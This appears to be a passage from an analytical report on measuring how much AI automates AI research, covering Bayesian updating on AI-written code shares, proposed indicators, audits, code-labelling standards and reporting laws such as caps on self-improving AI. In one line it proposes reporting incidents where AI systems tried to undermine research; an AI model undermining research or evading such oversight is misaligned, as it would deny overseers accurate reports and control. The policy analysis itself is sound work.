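A well-posed question would have settled most of this beforehand. For example:

> Will AI have written at least 90 per cent of the lines merged into Anthropic's own repositories in September 2025? Synthetic data, copied outside code and files generated by ordinary programs do not count. The answer will come from the first system card Anthropic publishes after September. If that card has not provided a figure by 31 December, the question is void.

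This specifies the company, unit, month, exclusions and source, and what happens if the source never appears, so the forecaster only has to add a probability. Redwood Research also wants Anthropic to publish such figures in system cards, where more people check the wording than in an interview. It would prefer forecasts about something more meaningful than lines of code, such as which engineering tasks AI can do unaided or how much it speeds engineers up.

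### How far a record should move an estimate

Even a perfectly defined measure of AI's share of research may be only weak evidence of the pace of research. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how little the share should change a forecast of that pace.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI has doubled a laboratory's research pace. The laboratory then reports an AI-written share of 80 per cent. She thinks the chance of it reporting such a figure is 95 per cent if AI has doubled its pace, and 80 per cent if not. Out of 1,000 such cases, AI would have doubled the pace in 300, and the laboratory would report the figure in 285 of those. It would also report it in 560 of the other 700. Her estimate therefore rises to 285/(285 + 560), or about 34 per cent.

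The same calculation is quicker with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 95/80, or 1.19. The forecaster would need evidence with a ratio of 3.5 to move from 30 to 60 per cent.

The example works quite differently if the report never comes. Only 15 of the 300 fast worlds lack it, compared with 140 of the 700 slow ones, so her estimate should fall to 15/155, or about 10 per cent. A high AI-written share is therefore better at ruling out a doubling when it is missing than at confirming one when it is there. (Her figures of 95 and 80 per cent have to allow for the chance that the company keeps quiet for some other reason.)

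Forecasters can easily overcount this kind of evidence. If five laboratories each report 80 per cent and a forecaster multiplies her odds by 1.19 for each report, her probability rises from 30 to 50 per cent. But all five reports have largely the same cause, the improvement in coding agents, so once she knows about the first, the other four should hardly change her forecast.

The probabilities must also account for how likely the company was to report the share, as well as how likely the share itself was. A company that publishes only flattering numbers will publish one almost regardless of which hypothesis is true, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1.

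### Ranking the records

A forecaster can rank the records first by how much each would differ between a fast and a slow scenario, then by delay and coverage. The difference comes first because even a daily count is of no use if it would look the same in both scenarios. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Record | Delay | Coverage of AI research | Power to separate fast from slow |
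|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research tasks that agents finish without help, from company logs | Weeks, if the company publishes | Good, for one company | Moderate |
| 2. Code output per person | Weeks to months | Good, but includes other engineering | Low to moderate |
| 3. Contribution statements in AI papers | Months | Published work only | Low to moderate |
| 4. AI-written share of company code | Weeks to months | Good, but includes other engineering | Low, and falling as it nears 100% |
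| 5. Marks in public commits | Days | Poor | Very low |
| 6. AI disclosures in medical journals | Months to years | Almost none | None |
| 7. Mentions of AI in patents | 18 months or more | Poor | None |

Task success comes first because a dramatic acceleration would be unlikely if agents still needed human help to finish most day-long tasks. Suppose an independent audit found that agents finished most week-long research tasks unaided, and the forecaster expected such a finding in 60 per cent of fast worlds and 15 per cent of slow ones. The likelihood ratio would be 4, and her estimate of the probability of a fast world would rise from 30 to 63 per cent.

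Commits rank low even though they appear within days, mainly because the repositories that matter most are private.

### Forecasting models and safety thresholds

Published forecasts of AI R&D automation mostly start from what AI systems can do. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when systems will reach milestones such as the "Automated Coder", a system that can do all of the coding. It puts that milestone three to five years later than the group's previous model, in significant part because the group now expects smaller research speed-ups before coding is fully automated.

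METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) contains a variable that looks as if it could come straight from a company's figures. It lets *f* be the share of AI R&D work that AI does. When AI does its share much faster than people would, Amdahl's law gives

speed-up = 1/(1 − *f*).

In this formula, *f* covers all the work, not only the code. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and AI now does 80 per cent of it without using any of their time, *f* is 40 per cent and the speed-up is 1.67. Wrongly using an AI-written share of code of 80 per cent as *f* would give a fivefold speed-up, far above any estimate in the previous section.

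The formula also shows why automation data could give little warning of a large speedup. Raising *f* from 40 to 45 per cent speeds up the work by only 9 per cent, but raising it from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the speed, from 10 to 20 times the original. A survey or an audit could easily miss a five-point change. Chan and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which AI does nearly everything but people still choose the research direction. Automating that last step could greatly speed up research while barely changing the metrics.

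METR's model is deliberately conservative in some respects. It assumes that AI never does quite all of the work, whereas the AI Futures Model allows full automation of coding at some level of capability. A METR researcher built METR's model in about 15 hours, so its 2032 date deserves less attention than its use of *f*.

Company safety policies set thresholds by how much AI helps research, not by the share of code it writes. As Chan and colleagues described these policies in March 2026, Anthropic's threshold is met when AI compresses two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. OpenAI's "High" threshold is met when a model is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. Google DeepMind recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

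A high AI-written share would not by itself put a company over any of these thresholds. That is sensible, because the share is only loosely related to the speed of progress, but it leaves outsiders with nothing they can count. To check Anthropic's threshold, they would need a measure of progress that goes back to 2018 and a way to separate AI's effect from that of extra computing power. To check OpenAI's, they would have to decide how much a good assistant contributes.

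### Two lists of better indicators

Two groups have proposed what to measure instead. Toner and colleagues' list, compiled from the Georgetown workshop, covers general AI abilities, tests of research skills, and signs from inside companies. One suggestion is to measure the share of improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship, as on a scientific paper.

Asking how many improvements AI deserves first authorship for is better than asking who typed the code, because it identifies who did most to produce each result. But a simple share counts all improvements equally. Suppose a laboratory makes 20 improvements to its training method in a quarter, and AI deserves first authorship for 8 of them, or 40 per cent. If those 8 account for only a tenth of the computing power saved, AI's share of the progress is nearer 10 per cent. The laboratory would also need people to decide who deserves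 first authorship, and researchers disagree about that even when all the candidates are human.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, with more emphasis on spending, working time, decisions and whether people can still oversee the research. The metrics don't include patents or author lists. Commits appear only as a possible proxy for a researcher's performance, and pull requests only as one kind of output to check for defects.

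| Indicator | Proposed by | What more automation would look like | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First authorship of improvements | Toner and colleagues | AI earns it more often | Depends on judgement |
| New kinds of work for people | Toner and colleagues | Fewer appear | Hard to count |
| Computing costs as a share of R&D spending | Chan and colleagues | The share rises | Chip prices and larger training runs also raise it |
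| Researchers' time | Chan and colleagues | Less coding, more directing and checking of agents | Software cannot see people think, and staff may object to it |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Chan and colleagues | People adopt its advice unchanged | Staff may understate it |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | Chan and colleagues | The list grows | Practice may differ from the rules |

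Spending data would be easy to collect, because companies already keep accounts of R&D for tax purposes, but the data are also easy to misread. Suppose a laboratory spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else, so computing is 75 per cent of its spending. If the price of computing then rises by 50 per cent and nothing else changes, that share rises to 82 per cent.

Headcount has a similar problem. Chan and colleagues warn that people may become more valuable just before full automation, since AI multiplies what each person can do. A laboratory could therefore keep hiring researchers until shortly before AI could do all of their work.

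Both lists include measures of progress itself, such as how much less computing power a company needs each year to reach a fixed level of performance. That measure doesn't show who did the research, so it cannot replace a record of contributions, but using both would be much more useful than using either alone. If AI's share of the ideas doubled and efficiency kept improving at the old rate, a forecaster would have reason to doubt that the ideas mattered much, or to suspect that research had become harder.

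Toner and colleagues mark three indicators as valuable and easy to collect now: the length of tasks AI can complete, measurements of research progress, and researchers' impressions. They rate the size and sophistication of the tasks companies hand to AI as valuable but not easy to collect now. This indicator includes the first-authorship measure. Most of Chan and colleagues' metrics describe automation that has already happened, so there may be little time left to respond by the time one of them looks alarming.

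### Why more data may not end the dispute

Better indicators may still not settle the main argument. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants who expected rapid progress and those who expected an early plateau could each explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other side.

In 2025, for instance, leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could treat this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame clumsy software and predict that the problem would soon disappear. They would also disagree about what it means if AI takes over more research tasks. The person who expected fast progress would take it as a sign that progress will continue, and the other would see AI finishing the tasks that were always easiest to specify and check.

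Both camps give the next observation about the same probability, so by Bayes' rule it cannot change either camp's view much. For example, one might give a 95 per cent chance that the AI-written share will pass 95 per cent at some company next year, while the other gives 90 per cent.

Looking for observations on which the camps disagree would be more productive, with forecasts written down before the observations are made. One promising candidate comes from what Toner and colleagues call the expanding-pie model, in which researchers keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Each quarter, a laboratory could list the tasks that only people can do and record how long each one stays on the list. If old tasks dropped off and few new ones replaced them, believers in the expanding pie would find that hard to explain. The list would be less useful for testing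 the view that AI will do nearly all the work but a shortage of computing power will hold back progress.

### What a better record would contain

A useful record would grade AI's contribution separately for each stage of a project. OpenAI already sorts its agents' work into six phases devised by Epoch AI, and the Agents4Science grades could serve as the scale, from A for almost entirely human work to D for almost entirely AI work. The table applies these phases and grades to the invented project from the first section, in which three researchers make a language model run on less memory.

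| Phase | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | The researchers chose the goal | A |
| Design | One of them thought of compressed storage, and together they planned the experiments | A |
| Build | A coding agent wrote 80 per cent of the merged code | C |
| Run | The researchers ran the experiments on a shared cluster | A |
| Analyse | The researchers interpreted the results | A |
| Communicate | A chatbot drafted the paper and they edited it | C |

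In the other version of that project, a chatbot supplied the idea and people did everything else. "Design" would get a C or a D and "Build" an A, so the record would distinguish two projects that a count of commits ranks in the wrong order. Measuring AI's effect on speed would also require the weeks spent on each phase and an estimate of how long that phase would have taken without AI.

People fill in forms late and give credit generously, so software should record as much as it can while the work happens. Agents already keep logs of what they were told and what they did. But an agent's log cannot record an idea that a researcher got from a chatbot on her phone, and someone reading the log may credit the agent with an idea that she thought of herself and typed into the prompt, so some of the grades will always depend on asking people.

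Random audits would keep people honest and their logs accurate. The auditor should choose which projects to examine, not the company. Even a small sample is a deterrent, because if a tenth of a company's entries are seriously wrong, checking 30 at random will turn up at least one bad entry about 96 per cent of the time. An audit of that size would show whether the company's own figure for AI's share deserves trust, but would not measure that share precisely.

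Definitions should stay fixed, and a company that has to change one should publish figures under both definitions for at least a few months. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a jump from 60 to 75 per cent comes from AI or from a decision to start counting scripts. Companies should also re-examine their older records. Kwa notes that Anthropic's internal data could at least partly settle whether its new code is worth less than its old code. Anthropic could start by having engineers grade a sample of changes from 2024 and 2026 without knowing the dates.

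Companies most want to hide the most informative details, so Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry. They suggest starting with the use of computing power, spending, AI's part in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems tried to undermine the research. Industry totals protect companies less when there are few of them. If three report and the government publishes the average, forecasters outside government would see only that average, while each company could use its own number to work out the average of its two rivals.

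### Labelling code as agents write it

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft open standard for automatically recording which lines of a code file came from a person, AI, a mixture of the two, or an unknown source. Each entry can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the lines. These records are far more detailed than a commit trailer, which covers the whole commit.

Git AI, an extension to Git, works on the same principle. It lists 12 supported agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which report exactly which lines they wrote. Its developers reject using detectors to guess authorship from the finished code, which is reasonable given how badly classifiers did in tests. Birkholz and Heldt (2026) have drafted a format that combines line labels with a verifiable record of the session, so that an auditor could see what the agent wrote and how it did so.

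Wide use of such labels could raise the recording rate for participating tools from an unknown figure to nearly 100 per cent, and make the correction formula almost unnecessary for them. It would still leave several problems unsolved.

The "mixed" label covers everything from a corrected comma to a complete rewrite. If a project has 5,000 lines labelled as AI, 3,000 as mixed and 2,000 as human, AI's share could be from 50 to 80 per cent. The labels also refer to line numbers in a particular version of a file, and Cursor leaves developers to decide where to store them and how to handle merges and rewritten history. Squashing, which already makes Codex nearly invisible in commits, could separate the labels from the code they describe.

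Cursor also states that the standard does not assess quality. Even a precise record that AI wrote 80 per cent of a repository would therefore raise the forecaster's estimate in the example above only from 30 to about 34 per cent.

Adoption is uncertain too. In April 2026 Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) placed the standard in its "Assess" category and reported early interest from teams that need to trace changes. Cursor, which sells a code editor, gains if the industry adopts its format, though the standard is vendor-neutral. Companies that want to track their own defects have the best reasons to install such tools. A contributor who hides AI use from a project that opposes it will not install one.

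### Reporting duties

Existing laws require little of this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but a company can comply without publishing any figures on how much research AI does.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, proposes a federal law requiring companies to report how they track progress towards recursive self-improvement. Companies would share their measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, and certified outsiders would check them periodically. In September, OpenAI repeated that the law should require companies to track this progress publicly. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, adds in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*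 that governments should develop common ways to measure this progress.

One point in the proposal's favour is that OpenAI would have to obey it. But it would let companies redact trade secrets from the reports, and Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings show how much companies can remove under that exception. The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks, so if Congress passed a weak version, it could replace stronger state reporting rules.

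The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, raises a more practical objection. It argues that the duties listed in the blueprint form a sequence, with prerequisites that the blueprint does not state. Comparable reports, for example, need a common measure, and OpenAI concedes that policymakers have no reliable way to measure this kind of progress. If a law required reports now, each company could use its own definition.

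Toner and colleagues describe a drawback of any strict disclosure mandate. Some workshop participants with government experience said that companies already share useful information informally. Once the law specifies what to disclose, lawyers may decide what companies share, and officials could learn less than before. A law could also lock in a measure that soon becomes useless, as the share of code written by AI nearly has. Toner and colleagues suggest detailed reports to the government, general ones to the public, and softer methods, such as invited testimony, where those work. They also recommend protecting whistleblowers, who could reveal a secret acceleration that the required reports didn't cover.

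In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a framework that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further than disclosure by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the resources they put into them, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider it the strongest of three current federal bills.

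On-site evaluators could see the logs that outsiders lack, which would solve much of the access problem. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. If it became law in January 2027, they would take effect in July 2028, four months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have built an automated AI researcher.

In December 2026, California lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), one bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories may use for recursive self-improvement and require independently verified monthly safety reports. The state's emergency services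 office would adjust the caps every quarter.

Monthly, verified reports would be much better than occasional blog posts if they included the figures behind the cap. But a cap gives companies a new reason to understate those figures. Suppose a laboratory devotes 30 per cent of its computing power to agents that do AI research, and a third of that work also improves a coding product it sells. If the laboratory counts the shared work as product development, it reports 20 per cent, and an auditor may struggle to prove it wrong. The state would also need a measure of research pace before the first report arrived, to decide which five laboratories are moving fastest.
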